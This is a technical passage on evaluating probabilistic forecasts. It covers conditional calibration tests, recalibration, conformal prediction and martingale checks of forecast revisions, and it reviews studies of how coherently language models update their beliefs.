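In the running example, we can calculate the split exactly. For the squared error of the mean, miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated and recalibrated means, discrimination is the variance of the recalibrated means, and uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which is 1. The forecaster who ignores the prior states a mean of x, but the recalibrated mean is x/2. The gap is therefore x/2, and since x has variance 2, the miscalibration is 0.5. The table also gives the split of the pinball loss for the stated 95th percentile.

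| Forecaster | Squared error of the mean | Pinball loss at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 = 0 − 0.5 + 1 | 0.073 = 0 − 0.030 + 0.103 |
| Evidence-ignoring | 1 = 0 − 0 + 1 | 0.103 = 0 − 0 + 0.103 |
| Prior-ignoring | 1 = 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 | 0.103 = 0.030 − 0.030 + 0.103 |
| Overconfident | 0.5 = 0 − 0.5 + 1 | 0.084 = 0.011 − 0.030 + 0.103 |

The evidence-ignoring and prior-ignoring forecasters had identical average scores, but splitting the scores into discrimination and miscalibration shows how they differ. The evidence-ignoring forecaster has no discrimination, while the prior-ignoring forecaster has as much as the correct one but loses all of the benefit through miscalibration.

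The overconfident forecaster matches the correct one in the middle column because its means are right. Its overconfidence appears only at the 95th percentile, so an evaluator has to check quantiles or thresholds as well as the mean.

Gneiting and Resin also divide miscalibration into a part that adding a constant to every forecast would remove and a part that would remain. Adding 0.34 units (0.07 percentage points) to each of the overconfident forecaster's 95th percentiles would correct them all, so that forecaster's miscalibration of 0.011 is all in the first part. The prior-ignoring forecaster's miscalibration of 0.030 is all in the second part, because that forecaster's 95th percentiles are too high after high reports and too low after low ones.

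They applied these methods to the Bank of England's quarterly inflation forecasts, issued since 2004. The one-quarter-ahead forecasts strayed only slightly from the diagonal, both for the probability of inflation at or below the 2% target and for the 75th percentile. At longer horizons, miscalibration generally grew and discrimination shrank. From four quarters ahead, miscalibration exceeded discrimination, so the forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast.

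### Conditioning on the evidence

The forecaster that ignores the evidence has zero miscalibration in both columns of the table. *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of the problem. If a model uses only part or a summary of the evidence, and gives the correct distribution conditional on what it uses, its PITs are uniform no matter how much it ignores. The paper also proves that the PITs are uniform among cases with the same evidence x if and only if the forecast for that x is correct.

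An evaluator who has the reports can therefore group the PITs by what the reports contained. In the running example, x is positive in months when the report's reading is above 2.8%. In those months, 75% of the evidence-ignoring forecaster's PITs exceed one half, because a high report usually precedes a high outcome and this forecaster's median stays at 2.8%. The share is 25% for the prior-ignoring forecaster. With about 29 independent months of positive x, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting either fault.

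Regression uses the size of the reading as well as its sign. The evaluator first converts each PIT to a normal score,

ζ = Φ⁻¹(PIT),

which follows N(0, 1) if the forecast is correct. Economists already use this conversion in the Berkowitz test, one of several that *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) applies. That test regresses each ζ on the previous one and checks the mean, the variance and the dependence over time together. Replacing the previous ζ with the report's reading x gives a test of the update.

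| Forecaster | Slope of ζ on x | Variance left over | Coverage of 90% intervals when the report points to 2.8% | Coverage when it points to 3.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Evidence-ignoring | 1/2 | 1/2 | 98% | 82% |
| Prior-ignoring | −1/2 | 1/2 | 98% | 82% |
| Overconfident | 0 | 2 | 76% | 76% |

This regression distinguishes all four forecasters. Coverage alone can't separate the forecaster that ignores the evidence from the one that ignores the prior, because they miss by the same amount in opposite directions.

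Evidence is rarely a single number. If it is a written report, the evaluator has to turn it into features, such as the energy reading, the wage reading or whether the report revised earlier data. A test can detect only faults related to the features it includes. If a model does not use the wage chapter, regressing the PITs on the energy reading will not reveal this fault unless energy and wages are related.

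Earlier forecasts can also serve as features, because if a forecaster uses them correctly, the PITs are independent of them. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) suggests testing this independence with regression trees, which group the cases by their features.

Grouping by outcome would make even a correct forecaster look wrong, so an evaluator who wants to check only high outcomes has to restrict the forecast in the same way. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) defines a conditional PIT for outcomes between a and b:

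(F(y) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)).

If inflation exceeds 3.2%, this check compares it only with the part of the forecast above 3.2%. The resulting values are uniform for an auto-calibrated forecaster. They can be used to test whether the shape of the tail is right, but not whether the forecaster gave inflation above 3.2% the right probability.

### Local coverage tests

A straight-line regression can miss a forecaster who is right after ordinary reports and wrong after unusual ones. Zhao and colleagues' local coverage test allows for more complicated patterns:

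1. Choose several levels α between 0 and 1.
2. For each level, mark every case 1 if its PIT is below α and 0 otherwise.
3. Use any regression method, such as a random forest or neural network, to predict the marks from the features. The prediction r(α, x) estimates the share of PITs below α among cases like x.
4. Average (r(α, x) − α)² over the levels.
5. Replace the PITs with random uniform numbers and refit the regression many times, to see how often chance gives a larger value.

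When the report indicates 3.2%, only 8% of the evidence-ignoring forecaster's PITs are below one half, so r(0.5, x) should be near 0.08. Zhao and colleagues recommend first testing all cases together by averaging the statistic from step 4 over them. If that test finds a fault, the evaluator can look for where it occurs, correcting for the number of places tested.

If the forecaster reports only intervals, the evaluator can test whether the evidence predicts which outcomes will fall outside them. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to predict from the evidence whether each outcome will fall inside its interval. If 90% intervals have the right coverage whatever the evidence, no classifier can achieve a better expected score than always predicting 90%. A classifier that does better on cases outside its training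 data therefore shows that coverage varies with the evidence.

With one choice of score, the improvement estimates the average gap between actual and stated coverage. For the forecaster that ignores the evidence, the true gap is about 8 percentage points, even though overall coverage is exactly 90%. An imperfect classifier will underestimate the gap on average, so failing to beat 90% may only mean that the classifier was weak.

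Simple grouping, by contrast, tends to overstate miscalibration. Even for a correct forecaster, the coverage of 90% intervals in groups of 20 cases differs from 90% by about 5 percentage points on average. Braun and colleagues found that modern classifiers detect faults with fewer cases than the usual group-based measures need. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) also learns how coverage varies with the features, and it reports undercoverage and overcoverage separately. That separation matters for the evidence-ignoring forecaster, whose intervals are too wide after ordinary reports and too narrow after extreme ones.

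### Learned maps of the PIT

A model that predicts the distribution of the PIT from the evidence can also repair the forecast. Write G(α | x) for the probability that the PIT is at most α when the evidence is x. If the stated distribution F(y | x) is continuous and strictly increasing, the outcome is at most y exactly when the PIT is at most F(y | x). The true distribution is therefore

P(Y ≤ y | x) = G(F(y | x) | x).

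For the evidence-ignoring forecaster, F(y | x) = Φ(y) and G(α | x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(α) − x/2) / √½). Substituting F(y | x) for α in G gives Φ((y − x/2) / √½), which is the correct update N(x/2, 1/2). All of the dependence on the evidence x comes from the map G, because the original forecast ignores x. A good result after the repair is therefore no evidence that the original model can update, and an evaluator who wants to test that ability should use the unrepaired forecasts.

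Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*, learned such maps with neural networks and applied them to estimates of galaxies' distances. Flexible maps need many cases, especially in the tails. Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, reduce that need by giving G a fixed form with two adjustable numbers:

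G(α | x) = 1 − (1 − α^a)^b, where a and b depend on x.

If a and b both equal 1, the PIT is uniform and the map leaves the forecast unchanged. Every case near x helps to estimate a and b, so the method can estimate the chance of an extreme outcome from mostly ordinary outcomes. If the true map has a different form, however, more data will not eliminate the error.

Cucuzzella and colleagues tested the method on the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts of storm intensity 24 hours ahead, with a normal distribution for the errors. The maps used wind, humidity and other conditions over the previous 12 hours. They were fitted to 171 Atlantic storms from 2000 to 2015 and tested on 95 storms from 2016 to 2022. The average CRPS improved by only 1%, from 6.72 to 6.65, but a version of the score that counts only the upper tail improved by 18%. A fully flexible map increased the typical error of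 the central forecast by 7%. Cucuzzella and colleagues also warn that a repair can make forecasts worse if the data used to fit it lack important predictors.

### Why no method works for every possible report

Local tests and maps assume that similar evidence calls for similar corrections. Without some such assumption, nobody can guarantee correct coverage for every value of a continuous feature. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between overall and conditional coverage with a doctor who gives each patient a 95% interval for the effect of a treatment. The intervals could contain the true effect for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25.

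A theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman limits what such guarantees can achieve. Suppose a method guarantees at least 95% coverage at almost every value of x, whatever the true distribution of the data. If x is continuous, the method's intervals have infinite expected length at almost every x. This is because a finite dataset almost never contains the same value of x twice, so the data can't rule out that outcomes at a new value behave differently from those at every neighbouring value. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) points to similar impossibility results for conditional means and medians.

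Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. Intervals with 99.5% coverage overall can achieve this. They miss in at most 0.5% of cases, so even if every miss fell in one group containing 10% of cases, that group would still have 95% coverage. For a normal forecast, these intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must cover every possible group of that size.

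Useful coverage guarantees are possible for a limited set of groups, such as patients who resemble one another in specified ways. To test updates, an evaluator can choose a few features of the reports in advance and check coverage among reports that share them. No test can show that a model handles every possible report correctly, because a long written report may never have a close match.

### Recalibration and conformal prediction

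Recalibration uses past errors to correct new forecasts. In the simplest version, the evaluator finds the cumulative distribution R of all past PITs and replaces each new forecast F(y) with R(F(y)). If 18% of past outcomes fell below their forecasts' 10th percentiles, the corrected forecast gives 18% probability to values below the original forecast's 10th percentile. *Modular Conformal Calibration* (2022) proves that a popular algorithm of this kind has a calibration error of at most 1/(n + 1) when fitted on n cases, or one percentage point for 99 cases. This guarantee covers only pooled calibration, and Dey and colleagues stress that, by design, correcting pooled PITs can't improve anything else.

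Recalibration can also depend on the forecast. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2023) turns a single predicted value into a distribution by running the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm at every threshold. The method uses only the order of the predictions, so given enough data it would turn the prior-ignoring forecaster's x into the correct distribution N(x/2, 1/2). It needs a large archive of similar cases. For temperatures at one location in Poland, the paper used 5,114 past forecasts and outcomes.

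With unlimited data, the three kinds of repair would give the following distributions in the running example.

| Repair based on | Overconfident | Prior-ignoring | Evidence-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All PITs pooled | N(x/2, 1/2) | N(x, 1), unchanged | N(0, 1), unchanged |
| The stated forecast | N(x/2, 1/2) | N(x/2, 1/2) | N(0, 1), unchanged |
| PITs given the report | N(x/2, 1/2) | N(x/2, 1/2) | N(x/2, 1/2) |

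Temperature scaling is a common way to fix miscalibrated forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It multiplies the log-odds of every stated probability by the same number, chosen to minimise the log score on past cases. Halving the log-odds, for example, turns 90% into 75%. The forecasts stay in the same order, so discrimination doesn't improve. Some language models' interfaces hide their probabilities, but *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows that temperature scaling is still possible. The method adds a chosen constant to the model's internal score for "yes", so that the model's answer reveals whether its probability exceeds a threshold. One such query per question is enough, although the estimates are noisier than with the full probabilities.

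Conformal prediction builds intervals with guaranteed overall coverage around any forecast. In the split version that Barber and colleagues describe, the evaluator fits a model on one part of the data and records the sizes of the model's errors on the rest. With 99 such errors, the 90th smallest becomes the half-width of a 90% interval for the next case. The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If inflation becomes more volatile, past errors will be too small to set the interval's width, and the guarantee no longer applies.

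The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the forecasts are. Given enough past cases, the method would produce 90% intervals of x/2 ± 1.16 for the correct forecaster, 0 ± 1.64 for the evidence-ignoring one and x ± 1.64 for the prior-ignoring one. All three have the right overall coverage, but the last two are centred on the wrong value.

Conformal methods can also produce a band of predictive distributions. Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, construct bands that are guaranteed to contain an auto-calibrated distribution, again assuming exchangeable cases. Their guarantee conditions on the forecast and not on the features behind it, so it is consistent with the impossibility theorem. It doesn't identify which distribution in the band is calibrated, so a wide band is of little use.

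### Testing a repair on fresh data

A recalibrated forecast will look calibrated on the data used to recalibrate it. In the five-month example, the recalibrated means have zero miscalibration, but the algorithm would have achieved this for any outcomes. In an extreme case, an evaluator could put each past month in its own bin and replace that month's forecast with its outcome. These forecasts would be perfectly auto-calibrated on the past months but would not help predict the next one.

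The evaluator therefore needs separate data for building the model, fitting the repair and testing the result. Related cases should stay in the same set. If two questions about the same inflation release were split between fitting and testing, the repair would be fitted to an outcome that is also used in the test. Cucuzzella and colleagues avoided this by splitting their storms by year. If the evaluator tries several repairs and keeps the one with the best test result, that result is biased too, and the chosen repair has to be tested again on new cases.

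Splitting the data makes each test weaker. An evaluator who fits the repair on half the cases needs about 630 cases in total, instead of 315, to detect a drop in coverage from 90% to 85%.

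## Checking the size and direction of revisions

Calibration checks have to wait for outcomes, which may take years. An evaluator can check revisions much sooner, because updated forecasts should agree on average with the forecast they replace. If a model gives a 16% chance that inflation will exceed 3.0%, but the average of its possible next forecasts is 25%, the original forecast should have been 25%.

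### Why revisions should average zero

Let A be an event, such as inflation above 3.0%, and suppose a report can have several possible contents x. After reading x, a correct forecaster states P(A | x). Averaging over the possible reports gives

Σ P(x) P(A | x) = Σ P(A and x) = P(A),

which is the probability the forecaster should have stated before the report. This is the law of total expectation, applied to one event. If pₜ is the probability stated at time t, then

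E[pₜ₊₁ | information at time t] = pₜ.

A sequence is a martingale if the expected next value, given what is known so far, equals the current value. This property applies to every point of a predictive distribution, so for each y, the updated values of F(y) should average to the earlier F(y).

Forecasts can still move a lot. A forecaster may know that Friday's report will cause a large revision. Most revisions can also go the same way if the rare ones in the other direction are large enough. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, and a gaffe reduces them to zero.

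The martingale equation doesn't include the outcome, so an evaluator could test this year whether a model's revisions to 100 forecasts average zero, even if the outcomes won't be known until 2030. Revisions should also average zero within any group of cases chosen using what the forecaster knew at the earlier date, such as forecasts that started above 50% or had just risen.

If the average revision isn't zero, the test doesn't show which forecast was wrong. An upward average may mean the model overreacts to news, or that its earlier forecasts were too low. As with outcomes, 100 revisions caused by the same oil shock provide little more evidence than one would.

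### How far the forecast should move

A similar argument links the size of revisions to the stated uncertainty. Let m₀ and v₀ be the mean and variance before the report, and m₁ and v₁ the mean and variance after it. The expected value of Y² must be the same whether we calculate it from the earlier forecast or average it over the updated ones:

v₀ + m₀² = E[v₁ + m₁²].

Since m₀ is the average of m₁, subtracting m₀² from both sides gives

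v₀ = E[v₁] + Var(m₁).

The earlier variance equals the average updated variance plus the variance of the updated means. So if a forecaster's reported variance falls on average after updating, the variance of the updated means must equal that average fall.

In the running example, the variance before the report is 1, and the stated chance of inflation at or below 3.0% is 84%.

| Forecaster | Average updated variance | Variance of updated means | Sum (should be 1) | Average updated chance of inflation at or below 3.0% (should be 84%) |
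|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 84% |
| Evidence-ignoring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 84% |
| Prior-ignoring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 72% |
| Overconfident | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 88% |

All four forecasters' means have an average revision of zero, so an evaluator who checked only that average would pass them all. Comparing the fall in each forecaster's variance with the mean squared revision of its mean reveals two of the faults. The prior-ignoring forecaster's variance stays at 1 after every report, which would be correct only if its mean never moved. The overconfident forecaster's variance falls by 0.75, but its mean squared revision is only 0.5.

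An evaluator needs about 100 independent reports to have an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence this way with a two-sided test at the 5% level. A coverage check needs only about 43 cases, but it can't start until the outcomes are known.

The evidence-ignoring forecaster passes because its mean never moves and its variance never shrinks. A forecaster who reverses the sign of every report and states N(−x/2, 1/2) also passes, because its forecasts move the right distance, though in the wrong direction. The sums in the table equal the variances of the average forecasts in the marginal calibration check, which compared them with the spread of the outcomes. This check compares them with the forecaster's own earlier variance.

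### Following one threshold over time

For forecasts that are revised many times, *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) suggests choosing a fixed value, such as 3.0% inflation, and tracking the stated probability that the outcome will be at or below it. This reduces the changing distribution to a single series of probabilities, which ends at 1 or 0 when the outcome is known. If the forecasts are correct, this series is a martingale.

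To check the direction of revisions, the evaluator takes many series of probabilities and regresses the latest change in each on the probabilities stated before it. Every coefficient should be zero. A negative coefficient means that high probabilities tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, so the forecasts were too extreme. The changes are usually much larger near the end of a series, so the evaluator needs standard errors that allow for unequal variances.

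The check on size adds up the squared changes. If the series starts at p and ends at p_T, which is 1 or 0, then

p_T − p = the sum of all the changes.

The outcome (1 or 0) minus the initial probability p equals the sum of all the changes in the forecast up to that outcome. If the forecast is a martingale, its changes are uncorrelated, so the cross terms disappear when we square both sides and take the average. The left side becomes the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p, so the expected sum of the squared changes is p(1 − p), whether the evidence arrives gradually or all at once.

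With a threshold of 2.8% in the running example, p is 0.5 and the total should average 0.25. It does for the correct and evidence-ignoring forecasters, but it averages 0.286 for both the prior-ignoring and the overconfident forecaster. Those two always state the same probability at this threshold, Φ(−x), so an evaluator can't tell them apart. The last column of the table shows that they differ clearly at 3.0%, so it helps to track several thresholds.

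Foster and Stine tested the method on 4,622 professional basketball games, with the score recorded every 15 seconds. One model predicted the winner from the score difference and which team was at home, so it treated a five-point lead in the first quarter like one with ten seconds left. Another gave the score difference more weight as the game went on. Each series of predictions started at 0.5, before the model had data on which team was at home, so the total squared change should have averaged 0.25. The table shows the results for the 1,161 games in the test season.

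| Predictor | Average total squared change | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference only | 0.437 | 0.1649 |
| Score difference weighted by time | 0.377 | 0.1598 |
| Weighted by time, then filtered | 0.253 | 0.1589 |

The models' squared errors differ by only a few per cent, but the total squared change shows that both unfiltered models moved far too much. An evaluator who looked only at the errors could not have known this, because nobody knows the lowest possible error for basketball.

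The filter in the last row removes excess volatility without refitting the model. It splits each forecast into contributions from each period's news, and uses many games to estimate how much weight the model puts on that news at later times. Suppose a basket in the first minute adds 4 percentage points to the forecast at first, 2 points at half-time and nothing at the end. The filter would use the average, 2 points, throughout. The contribution of old news then stays fixed, so each revision reflects only new information.

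Foster and Stine prove that the filter can't increase the expected total squared error of the forecasts in a game. They have no proof that it brings the volatility to the right level, although it did in this case. The filter also occasionally produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

### Movement and uncertainty reduction

The total p(1 − p) applies only to series that have reached their outcome. Augenblick and Rabin give a version for series that are still running. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in the stated probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

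The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability moves from p to q, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left side is movement minus uncertainty reduction. By the martingale property, q averages p, so the right side averages zero.

A forecast might go from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.6, and finally to 1 when the event happens. Its movement is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.29, and its uncertainty falls by 0.25, from 0.25 to 0. The equality holds only on average, so the excess of 0.04 isn't evidence of a fault.

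The total movement in a correct series of forecasts can be above or below the initial uncertainty, as two tosses of a fair coin show. Before the tosses, the chance of two heads is 1/4, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0 and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, so the total movement is 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, but no single path has that value. Longer series vary even more. Foster and Stine simulated 250 correct series that all started at 75%, and their totals ranged from near zero to far above the expected 0.1875. The average was 0.179, with a standard error of 0.02.

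A single path of forecasts can reveal incoherence only if it moves far more than expected. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, which is more than eight times its expected value. No single path can be rejected for moving too little, because a coherent forecast can reach certainty through many tiny revisions, as when a politician's chance of winning rises slightly with each day that passes without a gaffe. They recommend testing the average over many revisions whose combined movement is at least 3.

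For a numerical forecast, the corresponding equality is between the squared changes in the mean and the fall in the stated variance. The evaluator needs both the means and the variances, because means alone can't show that the forecasts are incoherent. For example, a mean could correctly jump repeatedly between 0.01 and 0.99 if there is a tiny chance of an outcome in the billions.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement was close to the reduction in uncertainty once the researchers had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

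Noise always adds movement. If each stated probability contains an independent error with variance σ², the measured excess grows by 2σ² per revision. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, errors that spread 95% of the readings over a 20-percentage-point range raised the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction from 1 to 1.08. The range would have had to be nearly 50 points wide to produce the forecasters' ratio of 1.2. A language model's answers may vary between runs, so an evaluator should average several runs before calculating the movement.

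The test also can't detect bias in revisions that start from 50%, because the factor 2p − 1 is zero when p is 0.5. A model that moved every forecast from 50% to 75% would pass, even though all its revisions go the same way. Checking that revisions average zero would reveal the bias.

Overreaction in some forecasts can also cancel underreaction in others when they are averaged together. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2023) reports an experiment in which 500 people saw signals of 16 different strengths about an event with a starting probability of 50%. People moved too far when the correct updated probability was below 60% and not far enough when it was above about 67%. The paper reports a similar pattern in sports betting and stock index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was months away and news was weak,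 but in the last two weeks they moved by the right amount or too little. An evaluator should therefore compare movement with uncertainty reduction separately for forecasts made at different times before the outcome.

### Language models revising without new evidence

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran early martingale tests of whether language models revise their predictions coherently. They tested models that are now several generations old, such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to generate results for the other 50. The generated results add no new information, so the model's prediction for the 100th patient should, on average, equal its prediction for the 51st.

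Falck and colleagues gave models a series of random values to continue. Given 50 coin flips, most models kept a stable average over the next 25, but GPT-4 drifted for two of the three coins. Drift was more common over 100 flips. Given 100 values from a normal distribution, every model they show except GPT-3.5 drifted within the next 50. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version with text about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models weren't doing Bayesian inference, at least on these artificial tasks.

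In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answer the same question repeatedly, showing each model its own earlier answers. In one example, Llama's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing a model a few of its own independent answers at the start reduced the drift, as did training it to match its own later probabilities.

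More coherence didn't always improve calibration. On a set of common-sense questions, starting with five of Llama's own answers instead of none raised its accuracy from 50% to 78%, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.13 to 0.20. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property ensures internal consistency but not calibration.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models talk themselves into their first impressions. They had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason step by step about forecasting questions, opinions from an online debating forum and decisions on academic papers. They then regressed each change in belief on the belief before it:

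change = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error.

The Martingale Score is the estimate of β₁, which should be zero. A positive score means that high initial beliefs tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall, a pattern called entrenchment.

The score was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for academic papers and 0.103 for opinions. A score of 0.037 means that a belief that starts 50 percentage points higher than another rises about 2 points more per reasoning step. Telling models to think critically barely changed the average across all set-ups (0.072, versus 0.075 with no instruction).

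Set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score near zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 you get by always saying 50%, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. He et al. found no such link for academic papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy.

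Sound reasoning can also produce a positive score, because it will push a model's first impressions further in the same direction if they are too cautious. Forecasts should then become more accurate, so the worse Brier scores count against this explanation, though they come from comparing set-ups that differ in other ways too.

The study covers only a model's own reasoning, and He and colleagues leave the response to new external evidence for future work. The probabilities come from GPT-4o, which read each chain of reasoning and assigned a probability after every step. He and colleagues instructed it to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score partly reflects how GPT-4o responds to the arguments. Its probabilities correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators, on small samples.

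Errors in these readings bias the score downwards. If the judge happens to read the earlier belief as too high, the next change will look too low. Suppose beliefs vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. A perfectly coherent model would then score

−0.05² / (0.25² + 0.05²) = −0.038.

This is as large as the average positive score for forecasting. So independent errors can't explain the positive scores, and the true entrenchment may be stronger than the study measured.

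### Language models given new evidence

When outside data arrive, models may make the opposite mistake. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds. The models could see the results of earlier rounds. A judge model used each model's reasoning to estimate how likely that model thought each ingredient was to be in the best combination. The researchers also inferred these beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.76.

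The models' beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell, and the Martingale Score was negative, so the models overreacted to the data. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones. The same pattern appeared when the researchers hid the chemical names or disguised the task completely.

Noise in the measured beliefs produces this pattern even for a coherent model, so Akke and colleagues corrected both measures for it. The overreaction remained. The contrast with He and colleagues' results suggests that an evaluator should test a model's revisions with the kind of evidence the model will receive in use, because results for reasoning alone, good or bad, may not carry over.

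Another approach is to ask a model how strong the evidence is and check whether its revision matches. According to Bayes' rule, if a piece of evidence is three times as likely under one hypothesis as under another, the odds between them should triple. In logarithms,

new log-odds − old log-odds = log of the likelihood ratio.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared the two sides of this equation in 6,460 cases. In one case, the hypotheses were that a speaker's favourite author was William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence was that the speaker preferred "social observers". The researchers took all the probabilities from the model itself, so the test measures whether they are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate.

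Imran and colleagues' Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the change in a model's log-odds and the log-likelihood ratio. It rose with model size, from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the revisions. A model that always moved its log-odds half as far as it should would still score 1, so the researchers also report the slope. It should be 1, but for the models in their main comparison it was between 0.30 and 0.48, which means those models moved less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied. The researchers don't know why, but the shortfall was larger for evidence whose wording the model assigned a low probability. They tested only models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

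A mismatch can also come from the likelihoods. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a forecasting system that prompted a model directly for the log-likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. The model's estimates were inflated and often had the wrong sign. Scoring the evidence separately under each hypothesis worked better.

Training can bring a model's revisions closer to Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three new flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The correct update is known in this task, so the researchers could compare each recommendation with an ideal Bayesian assistant's.

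A version of Gemma 2 9B trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, agreed with the assistant in 84% of cases. A version trained on the users' true choices agreed in 69%, and the original model did little better than chance. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, as coherence requires when the order carries no information.

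Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated the models' beliefs about the user's preferences from their internal activity. The version trained on the assistant's recommendations chose about as well as those beliefs allowed. The version trained on true choices had more information about the user than it used in its recommendations. A poor revision in a model's output may therefore come from how the model turns its beliefs into an answer.

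### Coherent revisions under a wrong model

A forecaster can revise coherently and still be badly calibrated. Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* proves that a forecaster who states a probability every day, learns the outcome and updates by Bayes' rule must nevertheless be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The result applies to all days together and to any infinite selection of days made without knowing their outcomes, such as those with a stated probability near 70%.

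The proof uses the martingale property. Each outcome is coded as 1 or 0, and the stated probability is subtracted from it. Under the forecaster's beliefs, this difference has an expected value of zero, whatever happened before. The differences are therefore uncorrelated, and none is larger than 1, so their average tends to zero.

This holds only under the forecaster's own beliefs. If outcomes follow a different model, an event that the forecaster considers certain may never happen. The theorem therefore implies that coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated, but that isn't a reason for anyone else to agree with them.

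In the running example, the true correlation between the report and inflation is 0.71. Suppose a forecaster knows how much reports vary but believes the correlation is 0.9. Using Bayes' rule, this forecaster states a normal distribution with mean 0.64x and variance 0.19. When the report points to 3.2%, the forecaster predicts 3.05% with a standard deviation of 0.09 points, while the correct forecast is 3.0% with a standard deviation of 0.14 points.

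The updated means have a variance of 0.81, and adding the stated variance of 0.19 gives exactly 1. The updated distributions average to N(0, 1), which was the forecast before the report. No test of the revisions can find a fault, however many reports arrive, but the forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 67% of outcomes. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test also fails to reject someone whose updates would be correct in a world different from the real one.

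They suggest adding the outcome to the end of each series as a final revision, which exposes the error here. The outcomes land at an average squared distance of 0.54 from the updated means, nearly three times the forecaster's stated variance of 0.19. Comparing variances this way doesn't catch the forecaster that ignores the evidence, because its final revisions have exactly the variance of 1 that it stated. To catch that forecaster, the evaluator still has to check whether the report predicts the final revision.

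## Testing the updating procedure on simulated data

Many forecasts come from an explicit statistical model, which can also generate artificial data. An evaluator can pick a true value, simulate the evidence it would produce, run the update and see where the true value falls in the updated distribution. The evaluator doesn't have to wait for real outcomes and can repeat the test as often as computing time allows.

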